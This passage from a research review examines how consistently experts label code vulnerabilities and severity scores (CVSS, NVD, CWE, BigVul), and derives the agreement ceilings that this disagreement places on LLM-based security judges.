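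The 97 raters had little information. Fifty-five said they did not know what the software does, and only 42 were confident in their score. They also followed different conventions. Under CVSS guidance, scorers should assume a reasonable worst case when they rate harm, but only 65 of the 196 participants said they usually do, while 121 said they consider a realistic scenario.

### Rating the same flaw twice

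Nine months after the main survey, 59 participants returned for a second round. Each rated four flaws, two of which they had rated before. Of these participants, 68% changed their severity band for at least one of the two repeated flaws. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band.

If each rating independently had a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of participants would change at least one of their two ratings. This matches the observed figure, so the changes do not seem to come from a few careless raters. Participants also did not become stricter or more lenient overall, as 27 ratings went up and 24 went down.

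Participants agreed with their own earlier severity band 57% of the time, while two different people agreed about 42% of the time on the same four flaws. Much of the disagreement between experts may therefore arise because each expert is inconsistent, and choosing different reviewers would not remove it. However, the participants who returned were volunteers and might not be typical.

### What education and experience add

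In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018) compared 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students specialising in security, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. After a seminar on CVSS version 3, each participant had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from their public descriptions. The researchers compared the answers with those of the group that maintains CVSS. They left out the scope metric because, as Wunder and colleagues note, even the maintainers disagreed about it.

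Security knowledge improved accuracy. On attack complexity, which has only two possible answers, the untrained students were wrong 47% of the time and the other two groups 35%. The professionals were no more accurate than the security students on most metrics, except on user interaction, where professionals were wrong 28% of the time and both groups of students 45%. On the other metrics, most mistakes were off by one step on the scale. The groups' severity estimates were only slightly off on average, which can happen even when individuals disagree a lot.

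The two studies differ on the effect of experience. In the earlier study, each additional year of experience improved professionals' accuracy on user interaction and privileges by roughly 20%, though this result is based on the 13 who completed a questionnaire. Wunder and colleagues found no effect of years spent using CVSS. This may be because experience helps people who are new to the scoring system, as the earlier participants were, and makes less difference once they use it routinely.

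Consulting the CVSS documentation while scoring and knowing what it prescribes did predict correct answers in the later survey. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy. Of the 196 users, 57 had never opened the specification. Hiring more senior reviewers is therefore unlikely to settle severity labels by itself, and giving reviewers the scoring rules might help more.

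### Disagreement in public records

CVSS users rarely score alone at work. The median assessment involves three people, and 55% of participants said colleagues always or often review their scores. The evidence is mixed on whether organisations agree more than individuals do.

Many CVE records contain two severity scores, one from NVD and one from the organisation that assigned the identifier, often the software's vendor. Baines, who writes for the security company VulnCheck, counted almost 25,000 such records and found that the two scores differed in 56% of them. For one flaw, CVE-2023-21557, NVD gave 9.1 and Microsoft gave 7.5, with no explanation of the difference. Rating one kind of harm as high instead of none would be enough to produce that gap. The 56% includes differences of any size, so the share of records with different severity bands must be lower.

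The same analysis checked whether cross-site scripting flaws were scored as requiring user interaction, which they always do under the CVSS guidance. The primary scores, nearly all of them NVD's, were wrong in 0.9% of cases, and the secondary scores in 16.5%. In the survey, 25% of raters answered incorrectly for the reflected flaw and 41% for the stored one. NVD's record suggests that trained analysts who apply one convention can be very consistent, at least where the rule is clear. VulnCheck keeps its own list of corrected scores and so has an interest in finding errors.

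However, NVD sometimes gives different scores to vulnerabilities with matching descriptions. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) found 2,234 groups of records with word-for-word identical descriptions, and the scores differed within 528 of them. In one group, the ratings for three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product range from medium to critical. Counting descriptions with the same meaning, the problem affected 12,866 records, about a tenth of the total, and the privileges metric differed most often. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because two distinct flaws can share a vague description and an analyst may have seen other evidence. Even so, a judge that sees only the description cannot reproduce both scores.

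### The type of weakness

Databases also differ on what kind of flaw a vulnerability is. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) audited NVD's CWE labels for 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Their language-model tool chose a label for each vulnerability from its description, advisory, patch and code, without using NVD's label. A second model then judged each case where the two labels differed.

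NVD's label matched the tool's exactly in 49.7% of cases. In another 31.4%, the labels differed but both were defensible, for instance because one was a broader category. The evidence contradicted NVD's label in 3.6% of cases, and the tool was wrong in the remaining 15.3%. The audit therefore found about 96% of NVD's labels correct or defensible.

Two researchers reviewed the 564 labels the tool had flagged as contradicted and confirmed that 434 were wrong. The most common error was naming a consequence instead of the cause. In CVE-2026-26014, for example, software reused a number that an encryption method requires to be unique, which let attackers recover a key. NVD labelled this exposure of sensitive information. In CVE-2024-25618, NVD recorded missing authentication, while the assigning organisation recorded improper authentication. The assigning organisation's label was better supported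 because users did have to log in.

The confirmed errors are more trustworthy than the overall percentages, which depend on the tool. The tool chose the right label for 85 of 100 test vulnerabilities, but the researchers had kept only cases where both agreed that NVD's label was clearly correct, and contested cases are probably harder. Still, the large share of defensible alternatives means that a study scoring a judge by exact match with NVD would count many reasonable answers as errors.

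### Fewer second opinions

NVD used to score the severity of every vulnerability itself, even if the assigning organisation had already provided a score. In April, NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, announced that it would no longer do this routinely. It now selects vulnerabilities for detailed analysis by risk and lists the rest as lowest priority. It also moved its backlog of records published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can still request a separate score by email.

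The reason is the volume of CVE submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any earlier year. By 18 November 2026, the year's disclosures had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). The arrangement may change again, since NIST asked in August for public comment on modernising the database for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

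The change removes a free source of paired expert scores for validating judges. Many new vulnerabilities will have only one score, often from the vendor, and the record won't show whether another expert would agree. A drop in conflicting scores after April 2026 would therefore not be evidence that experts agree more. Researchers who need a second opinion on recent vulnerabilities will usually have to collect it themselves.

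### The case for CVSS

Most users still want to keep CVSS. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 146 of 196 participants agreed that it is useful for managing vulnerabilities, and 142 wanted to use it in future. Although 169 agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them, only 97 agreed that there is too much inconsistency. Rough scores may well be good enough for deciding which flaws to look at first, particularly since most disagreements are by a single severity band.

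There is also evidence that the formula itself works as intended. Its maintainers built it by assigning severity levels to real vulnerabilities and fitting an equation to those judgments. Critics have questioned the equation's odd-looking constants, so Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*. They had 12 of the maintainers' experts compare the severity of the 66 combinations of answers that cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in NVD. They then combined the experts' judgments by vote and looked for the scores closest to CVSS that were fully consistent with the result. The published scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

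This test is fairly lenient, because many sets of scores can fit the same comparisons and the researchers used the closest set. It also takes the answers as fixed, so it supports only the step from answers to score. The survey found the disagreement in the earlier step, when evaluators choose the answers.

A shared set of questions is useful even when people answer them differently. "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring," one participant wrote. If one reviewer calls a flaw "critical" and another calls it "high", they may not know what they disagree about. If both have filled in the CVSS metrics, they can compare their answers and find the difference, which for the Webmin flaw was whether the attacker needs to log in.

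## Why do experts disagree?

Experts disagree about whether code is secure mainly because one of them made an error, they differ in strictness, or the item they reviewed doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. In audits where these causes can be separated, most disagreements look like differences in strictness. When reviewers see only a single function, missing information is probably the bigger problem, because whether the function is secure usually depends on code elsewhere.

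### Telling the three kinds apart

A reviewer's answer is an error if the reviewer would change it after seeing the evidence, so we can test for errors by showing reviewers the evidence. For instance, most raters who overlooked the administrator login in the CVSS survey would presumably correct their answer if someone pointed out the login.

Reviewers differ in strictness when they accept the same facts but set different thresholds for calling code insecure. To test for this, researchers can show both reviewers the same evidence and ask each to write down the facts they relied on and the rule they applied. If the reviewers list the same facts but different rules, their disagreement is about strictness.

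Differences in strictness can also show up statistically. In both BigVul panels, most disagreements ran in one direction, because the stricter reviewer flagged nearly everything the more lenient one did, and more. Of the 17 disagreements between the engineers who labelled RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues, 15 also ran in one direction. This pattern is not conclusive, since a reviewer who regularly overlooks one type of flaw would also produce it.

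When experts score on a numerical scale, differences in strictness appear as an offset between their scores. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities of language models, had three experts score the same items. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.8, but one was consistently stricter and never used the top of the scale for harm. The framework's model judge ranked the items roughly as the experts did, but its scores were about 24 points higher on one measure and 18 on the other. Such an offset does not affect rank correlation but greatly lowers exact agreement.

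An item is indeterminate if more than one answer is defensible on the information given. A reviewer can show this by describing two situations that both fit everything in the item but require different answers. Reviewing such an item more carefully will not determine which answer is correct.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates variation in human ratings caused by real differences in interpretation from variation caused by lapses of attention. It also includes the effect of forced choice. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one if the form offers nothing else.

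When raters must pick a single answer, a choice between two acceptable answers can look like an error. Some of the CVSS users who changed their severity band on a second rating may have been careless, but others may have found both bands acceptable and picked a different one each time. Researchers could distinguish these cases by letting raters mark every answer they consider acceptable.

### How often a function is not enough

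The most detailed evidence on indeterminacy comes from Risse and colleagues, who questioned the standard test for automated vulnerability detectors. In this test, the detector must decide whether a single function is vulnerable. Of 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024, 71 used this test.

The researchers started from their audit of 300 randomly chosen functions from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, which span 80 open-source projects. They had confirmed 151 of these functions as the source of a vulnerability.

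They judged that nobody could detect any of the 151 vulnerabilities without looking beyond the function. An earlier version of the paper, in which one researcher labelled all the functions and another checked 200 of them, had 152 vulnerable functions and reached the same result. The missing information was of several kinds:

| What the answer depended on | Functions (of 151) |
|---|---|
| how another function behaves | 73 |
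| which arguments callers pass in | 64 |
| global variables and macros | 9 |
| type declarations | 3 |
| the user's system, such as whether a certain file exists | 2 |

The team also examined 90 functions labelled "secure", 30 from each dataset, and for 82 of them could think of a reasonable program in which the function would cause a vulnerability. Altogether, 233 of the 241 functions (97%) depended on outside context, which is consistent with the paper's claim of more than 90%.

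### One function, two callers

One of the functions comes from TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine learning models on phones and other small devices. It splits data into equal parts. This simplified version keeps the lines that matter:

```
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0) return ERROR;
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

The `%` sign computes the remainder of a division. If `num_splits` is zero, the program tries to divide by zero and crashes. Whether that can happen depends on the caller. Here are two invented ones:

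```
/* Caller A */
if (num_splits < 1) return ERROR;
size = slice_size(input_size, num_splits);

/* Caller B */
num_splits = read_number(uploaded_file);
size = slice_size(input_size, num_splits);
```

Caller A rejects zero, so `slice_size` never receives it and is safe. The same function is unsafe with caller B, because an attacker can upload a file that contains a zero and crash a service that other people rely on. A reviewer who sees only `slice_size` has to guess what its callers do, and two careful reviewers may guess differently. The flaw in the real function is CVE-2021-29599.

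The answer also depends on who supplies the file. If caller B reads only files that the program's own developers wrote, a zero would cause an ordinary bug.

### How strong is the 90% figure?

The result for "secure" functions is the weaker of the two, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable program. For example, the researchers wrote a short program that crashes `HTTP_Clone`, a function from the web cache Varnish that copies fields from one record to another, by passing it a null pointer, which refers to no record. Many C functions would fail this way, and C programmers often rely on the caller to supply valid pointers. A reviewer who follows that convention could fairly call `HTTP_Clone` safe. The 82 constructed programs show that reviewers cannot prove these functions safe in isolation, but they don't show that experts would often disagree about them.

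A more recent estimate for vulnerable functions is lower. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, found that 99 of 138 vulnerable functions (71.7%) required evidence from outside the function. In 60% of those cases the evidence was in a function that the code calls, and in 19% it was in a caller's checks. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the functions after reading each one and a summary of its confirmed defect. The summary may have made some flaws seem more obvious than they would to a reviewer without it, which would lower the estimate.

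Even on the lower estimate, reviewers cannot tell whether most vulnerable functions in such samples are vulnerable when they see each function alone. Both estimates may be specific to the kind of code sampled, which for Risse and colleagues was mainly C. They do not apply to reviewers who can read the whole project.

Automated detectors nevertheless score well on these datasets. To find out how, Risse and colleagues trained a classifier using only the word counts of each function. They compared its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of vulnerable functions flagged, with that of the best published detector. The classifier scored 0.86 against 0.96 on BigVul and 0.62 against 0.68 on Devign, but only 0.11 against 0.48 on DiverseVul. A model can therefore match many labels without identifying the flaw, so high agreement on indeterminate items is weak evidence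 that it has detected vulnerabilities.

### Bug or vulnerability?

Some disagreements persist even when everyone can read the whole program, because experts define "vulnerability" differently. In curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, someone reported an integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space that holds it. The flaw was recorded as CVE-2020-19909, with a severity score of 9.8. Nobody disputed that the overflow existed, but people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability and how much it mattered. According to *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025), curl's main maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, asked MITRE to withdraw the record. MITRE refused because the overflow was a real weakness that could affect security, but after further discussion the score fell to 3.3.

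An older version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* stated that a patch for a bug does not prove that a vulnerability exists, and allowed records to be marked "disputed". Datasets that use patches to label functions are subject to the same uncertainty.

Open-source maintainers also apply different thresholds. In interviews for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve* (2024), nine maintainers associated CVEs with a detailed demonstration, higher severity and a real effect on security, while 11 said they had little or no understanding of how CVEs get published. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) found no valid reason for failing to request a CVE in 226 of the 250 reports it examined. The researchers decided what counted as a valid reason, so the count partly reflects their strictness.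 The absence of a CVE is therefore poor evidence that an expert considered the code safe.

### Which function carries the flaw?

A patch often changes several functions, and reviewers must decide which of them to call vulnerable. The fix for CVE-2019-11922 in zstd, a compression library, changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four "vulnerable". When Zhang and Chen ran the old code, they found that one of the four writes a byte past the end of a buffer. The patch added a size check to that function and only debugging messages to the other three, one of which calls the faulty function. A reviewer would label two of the functions vulnerable if they count callers, and one otherwise.

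This problem is fairly common. Zhen Li and others, cited by Risse and colleagues, found that the patch and the harmful operation were in different functions for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities they studied.

Differences over attribution also explain many of the disagreements between people and automated audits. Zhang and Chen's system disagreed with Risse and colleagues on 21 of 92 BigVul functions. In 17 of these cases, the system confirmed a flaw in a function that the human reviewers had called secure. The reviewers had blamed another function in the same patch in seven of the 17 cases, and had decided that the patch was not a security fix in the other ten. The system counts any real defect it can trigger in the function, even if it is not the reported CVE, so its criterion differed somewhat from the reviewers'.

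### Flaws outside the threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who the attacker is, what access they have and what must be protected. Two reviewers with different threat models can agree on what the code does and still give opposite verdicts.

The Linux kernel's developers have had to spell out their threat model. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs*, most bugs reported through the security team are ordinary bugs that people misclassified because they did not know this model. In *Documentation*, a patch that tries to define what qualifies as a security bug, Tarreau (2026) attributes a rise in security reports to automated tools. The new guidance reserves the private security list for urgent, easily exploited bugs that give an attacker abilities they should not have on a correctly configured system. The developers also ask reporters whether the bug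 "actually crosses a trust boundary", according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

Written rules still leave room for judgment. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, promises local users a "fair share" of the machine's resources. A reader objected that any unfairness in how the scheduler divides processor time could then count as a security bug. Greg KH (2026), a kernel maintainer, replied on the mailing list: "Within reason of course, please use your best judgement."

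Some projects have rules that a reviewer could not guess from general expertise. In the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *cve criteria*, functions marked `@internal` fall outside the supported security boundary, so outside code must not call them directly. A reviewer who doesn't know this rule might report a flaw that the project would reject. Such an item is indeterminate until the reviewer learns the rule. If the project has no rule, or a vague one, the remaining disagreement comes from how strict each reviewer is.

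Organisations that assign CVE identifiers can also disagree about whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE Program, record one such case, between a vendor that assigns its own identifiers and another assigning organisation.

### Matching the remedy to the disagreement

Reviewers make fewer errors when they have more time, a second reader or a demonstration of the flaw, because they overlook less. These measures do little to resolve differences in strictness, because careful reviewers who define a vulnerability differently will still disagree, and will do so more consistently.

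A clearer rubric reduces differences in strictness. For the two BigVul panels, it would have had to state whether a function that only calls vulnerable code counts as vulnerable. But a rubric can also hide the fact that reviewers lack the information to decide. If the rubric has reviewers label every doubtful function vulnerable, they will all give the same answer for `slice_size` without knowing any more about its callers. Their kappa may rise even though they are still guessing.

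Indeterminate items need more context or a "cannot decide" answer. Context helps when it supplies the missing fact. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux function that uses the result of a helper function without checking that the helper succeeded. The helper can fail when memory runs out, but only code further down the call chain shows this. Small models such as Qwen3-4B consistently classified the function as safe when given it alone, and adding the helper's code let them recognise the flaw. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) tested simple ways of including context and found that adding code indiscriminately is less useful.

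Answering "cannot decide" is more honest than guessing. But Risse and colleagues point out that if nearly every function depends on context, a reviewer or detector that abstains whenever context is missing will rarely give a verdict.

A conditional answer preserves more information. For `slice_size`, it would be "vulnerable if an attacker can make `num_splits` zero". *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* takes this approach and calls its function-level findings "potential" vulnerabilities. It measures success by recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that at least one finding matches. Recall alone does not penalise unnecessary warnings, so a tool could raise its score by listing as many conditions as possible. Someone still has to check which conditions hold in the real program.

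## What ceiling does expert disagreement set for a judge?

A judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. In the validation of the RiskyPy judge, two experts agreed on 66% of programs, yet a judge could have matched them on 83% on average. The 83% figure is the agreement ceiling, the highest agreement with a given set of expert labels that any judge could reach. The ceiling is usually higher than the agreement between the experts, so a judge that exceeds human agreement may still be making many avoidable mistakes.

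### An assumption without a source

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this assumption in research on language processing. They quote six papers that state it, none of which cites a source. A professional literature search service also found no source, but it found six papers with 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between human annotators. The median score of these systems was 0.84, and the median human agreement was 0.75.

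The service searched for counterexamples, so the 20 systems do not show how common counterexamples are. The systems that fell short had a median score of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for the annotators. The result can also depend on what counts as human agreement. In one of the six papers, on events in clinical notes, many systems scored at least as high as the annotators' agreement with each other, but only a few beat the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

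Resnik and Lin's statement is more careful than the others quoted because it is about measurement. They wrote that human agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". Disputed labels make it harder to tell a good judge from a perfect one, but they do not stop a judge from scoring above the experts' own agreement.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators gave random yes-or-no labels, with the probability of a "yes" depending on one feature of the item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of these labels, half from each annotator. On 100 new items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35.

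The model agrees with annotators more often than they agree with each other because it is consistent. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of answering "yes" to an item. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but a model that always answers "yes" agrees with either of them with probability 0.70.

The model's lead grew when the annotators differed in strictness, because it learned a threshold between theirs and so was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. It led in 46 of the 54 settings that the researchers tried, including one in which the annotators had a realistic kappa of 0.61. In the other eight, the annotators relied on a second feature that was missing from the model's input.

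Those exceptions matter for code security. If the experts also read the patch and the CVE report, a judge that sees only a single function is missing information in much the same way. The simulated models had learned from the annotators they were tested against, but a general-purpose language model usually has not, so it may be stricter than both experts or more lenient than both.

### Fifty programs and two experts

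In the RiskyPy validation by Lunghi and colleagues, two software engineers with eight and seven years of experience labelled 50 randomly chosen programs using the same definition as the judge, GPT-5.1. The engineers agreed with each other on 33 programs (66%, kappa 0.361), and the judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of programs and with the other on 72%.

The published counts and kappas are enough to reconstruct every combination of verdicts:

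| First expert | Second expert | Programs | Judge: secure | Judge: insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secure | secure | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| secure | insecure | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| insecure | secure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| insecure | insecure | 18 | 4 | 14 |

With two experts and two possible answers, the ceiling on a judge's average agreement follows from the counts alone. If the experts agree on a program, the judge can match both. If they disagree, it matches exactly one of them, whatever it answers. Its average agreement with the two experts is therefore at most

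```
p_o × 1 + (1 − p_o) × 1/2 = (1 + p_o) / 2
```

When two experts agree on 66% of programs (p_o = 0.66), a judge's average agreement with them can be at most 83%. A judge that copied one expert's answers would match that expert on every program and the other on 66%, which also averages 83%.

The GPT-5.1 judge averaged 73% agreement with the experts. The 17 disputed programs added an average of 8.5 matches, as they would have for any judge. The ten-point gap to the ceiling therefore comes entirely from five programs on which the judge contradicted both experts. In kappa terms, the ceiling is about 0.68 and the judge averaged 0.465.

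Lunghi and colleagues point out that the judge agrees with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other, but this is a low bar when experts disagree so much. A judge that matched both experts on only 25 of the 33 undisputed programs, and one expert on each of the 17 disputed ones, would average (25 + 8.5)/50 = 67% agreement with them, above their 66% agreement with each other. Yet it would contradict both experts on almost a quarter of the programs they agreed about. If the experts agreed on 90% of programs, a judge would need to match them on about 94% of the undisputed ones to exceed their agreement with each other.

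The five contradictions are more informative than the judge's 73% average. In four of them, the judge called a program secure that both experts had called insecure. If the experts were right, this judge misses flaws more often than it raises false alarms. But five programs is a small sample, and the experts may have been wrong about some of them.

### What would a perfect judge score?

The 83% ceiling is about matching labels, and the labels may be wrong. To estimate what a judge that is always right would score, suppose that both experts have the same accuracy, a, whether a program is secure or insecure, and that they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

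```
p_o = a² + (1 − a)²
```

With observed agreement p_o = 0.66, each expert's accuracy a is about 0.78. A perfect judge agrees with an expert whenever that expert is right, so it would score about 78% against either one.

A perfect judge would score below the 83% ceiling because the experts sometimes make the same mistake. Under these assumptions, both experts would be wrong on about 5% of programs, or two or three of the 50, and a perfect judge would disagree with them on those. A judge would have to repeat the experts' shared mistakes to reach 83%.

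The same reasoning can convert a judge's agreement into an estimate of its accuracy. *TripScore* (2025), which evaluates travel plans, does this for questions with three possible answers. Pairs of its annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, which implies that each was about 84% accurate. A model that matched the annotators 60.3% of the time would then be about 69% accurate. The calculation also closely predicted how often all three annotators agreed, which was 59% of the time.

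For RiskyPy, this method would put the judge's accuracy at about 91%, but that figure isn't credible because the method's assumptions fail. If the experts were equally accurate and made independent, symmetric errors, each would be equally likely to be the more lenient one in a dispute. The first expert was more lenient in 15 of the 17 disputes, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance in only about one study in 400. A difference in strictness between the experts explains the split much better.

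If the experts disagree because one is stricter, a perfect judge has no single expected score. If the first expert's standard is right and that expert applied it without error, a perfect judge would score 100% against the first expert and 66% against the second. If the second expert's standard is right, the two scores swap. Which standard is right cannot be determined from the labels, so the 78% should not be a target for this judge.

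### Mistakes that experts share

The independence assumption also fails if experts tend to overlook the same flaws. The accuracy inferred from their agreement is then too high, because experts who make the same mistake still count as agreeing. Even a weak correlation of 0.23 between the two experts' errors would lower the accuracy implied by 66% agreement from 78% to about 67%.

The judge may have the same blind spot as the experts. The experts and the judge all called 14 of the RiskyPy programs secure. Suppose that five of these contained a subtle flaw, such as a password check whose running time reveals part of the password, and that the experts were right about all the other undisputed programs. The judge would still match the experts on 28 of the 33 undisputed programs, or 85%, but it would be right about only 23, or 70%.

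Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human judgments on 20 datasets. They acknowledge that models and people may appear to agree because they have similar biases. For ratings on a scale, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They offer a speculative explanation, suggesting that non-experts rely more on surface features. If the same is true of code, validating a judge against general software engineers could overstate how well it would match security specialists.

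Agreement among several language models is weak evidence that they are right, particularly when the criteria leave room for interpretation. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three human raters and found that the models agreed with each other more than they agreed with the people. On a rubric about task quality, the models' agreement with people was 88% of the agreement between people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66%.

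### Severity bands and scores

The formula (1 + p_o)/2 does not carry over to severity, because a judge choosing among five bands can contradict both experts even when they disagree. But the most common answer still matches a random rater at least as often as another rater does. To see why, let p_k be the share of raters who choose band k, and let p_max be the largest of these shares. A judge that gives the most common answer matches a random rater with probability p_max. Two random raters match with probability

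```
Σ p_k² ≤ p_max × Σ p_k = p_max
```

The inequality holds because no share is larger than p_max, and the last step holds because the shares add up to 1. The two probabilities are equal only when every band that anyone chose is equally popular. No answer can match more raters than the most popular band does, so p_max is the ceiling for a single item.

In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 97 CVSS users rated a cross-site scripting flaw, and 49 of them chose medium. A judge that answered "medium" would match 51% of these ratings, the most any single answer could match, while two raters agree 37% of the time. Across all eight flaws in the survey, this ceiling averages 55% and agreement between raters averages 41%. The published severity bands also match 55% of the ratings, so they predict these raters' choices about as well as any single set of answers could.

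The most common answer can still be wrong. A judge would arguably be right to give a 0 to the two weaknesses that do no harm by themselves, but it would match fewer than 10% of the raters.

Researchers often measure agreement on numerical scores with correlation or weighted kappa. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derived ceilings for both by treating each rater's score as the true score plus random error. If the correlation between two raters is ρ, a perfect judge has a correlation of √ρ with one rater. Its correlation with the average of the two raters is higher, √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)), because their errors partly cancel. If ρ is 0.5, the ceilings are 0.71 and 0.82.

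Uto also calculates what a judge would score if its errors were as large as one rater's. In the same example, that judge's correlation with the two-rater average would be 0.58, so a judge can beat the raters' agreement with each other without being more accurate than they are. Uto checks the perfect-judge ceiling in simulations with very noisy raters, where the weighted kappa between two raters was 0.48 but a judge that always gave the true score reached 0.80 against their average. The formulas assume that raters' errors are unrelated and average out to zero, so they do not account for blind spots that raters share.

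Human agreement is still a useful benchmark for deciding whether a judge could replace one rater. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge "human-like" if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. The judges that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816. A judge that scored far above the human average would also fail, so passing shows that a judge resembles a typical annotator, not that it has reached an upper limit on agreement.

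### Too few raters make the ceiling look too high

When only a few people rate each item, the measured ceiling is too high on average. Suppose that all qualified reviewers are evenly split on whether a program is secure. No judge can match a randomly chosen reviewer more than half the time. But if only two reviewers rate the program, the ceiling will appear to be 100% when they agree and 50% when they disagree. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 75%. With five reviewers the average estimate is 69%, and with 97 it is still 54%. The bias is smaller when one answer is clearly more popular.

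The 83% ceiling for RiskyPy is exact for the labels of those two experts, but it is too high as an estimate of how well a judge could match a new reviewer. Suppose the two experts are typical of a larger pool. Two very different situations would lead them to agree on 66% of programs:

| Programs | Agreement between two reviewers | Best possible agreement with a new reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| all equally contentious, with 78% of reviewers on one side | 66% | 78% |
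| 32% clear to everyone, reviewers evenly split on the rest | 66% | 66% |

For any mixture of clearer and more contentious programs, the ceiling falls between these extremes. Labels from two experts are not enough to locate it, because when the two disagree on a program, it is unclear whether reviewers in general would split evenly or one expert gave an unusual answer. The judge's average of 73% suggests that the ceiling is above the very bottom of the range, though with only 50 programs the margin of error is wide.

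Researchers can bracket the ceiling with an upper and a lower estimate. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) predicted each participant's answers from the group's average answers. The upper estimate included the participant's own answers in the average, and the lower one left them out. With only two raters, the lower method predicts each rater from the other, which gives their observed agreement. Human agreement is therefore better treated as a low estimate of the ceiling than as the ceiling itself.

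The method used to estimate the ceiling can change whether a classifier appears to have reached it. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied GoEmotions, a dataset of texts that about three people each labelled for emotion. With seven categories, the raw labels imply that even the best possible classifier would be wrong 26% of the time. Correcting for the small number of annotators raises that figure to 39%. A representative public classifier was also wrong 39% of the time, which is far from the ceiling under the raw estimate but at the ceiling under the corrected one.

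Some of the disagreement may also come from careless labelling, which a better classifier would not have to reproduce. Removing an estimate of this noise from the raw labels lowers the unavoidable error rate to 20%. Inoshita concludes only that at least a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable, and treats a classifier that beats its estimated ceiling as a warning sign, since the ceiling may be wrong or the test labels may have leaked into training.

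### One expert, a panel or the truth

A judge can score higher against a panel's majority than against individual experts without being any more accurate about whether code is secure. Suppose that 60% of reviewers would call a program insecure. A judge that gives this answer matches 60% of individual reviewers but the majority in 68% of randomly chosen five-person panels, because voting cancels some of the variation between reviewers.

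Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between individual annotators can make the judge look superhuman. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators and a judge labelled 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each annotator but 0.729 against their majority. The paper notes that 0.729 is higher than the kappa for any pair of annotators. However, this comparison favors the judge, because only the judge was scored against the majority.

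The same paper also has a fairer comparison. The judge's correlation with the mean of all four annotators was 0.698. Each annotator's correlation with the mean of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. The judge is still ahead, but by less, and part of its lead may come from the mean of four annotators being less noisy than the mean of three.

The difference is larger in *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for rating scientific figures. A model-based agent came within one point of the raters' mean 93.4% of the time, while two raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. *SciFigQual-Bench* cautions that agreement with a mean and agreement between two raters are different quantities.

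RiskyPy's agreement figures are also easy to misread. Its judge of whether programs work matched the majority of three experts on 25 of 30 programs. Its security judge, which uses the same model, has a lower average agreement of 73%, but this is with individual experts rather than the majority. These figures therefore do not show that the model is better at judging whether code works than whether it is secure.

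One rater's agreement with the panel is not a ceiling either. Bavaresco and colleagues used this figure as an estimated "upper bound" for their models. GPT-4o exceeded it when rating generated recipes, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.65, though the models remained well below it on most of the datasets. The researchers explain that their bounds are subject to error, but a consistent judge could exceed such a bound even if the estimate were exact, because a single noisy rater is not the best predictor of the panel's answer.

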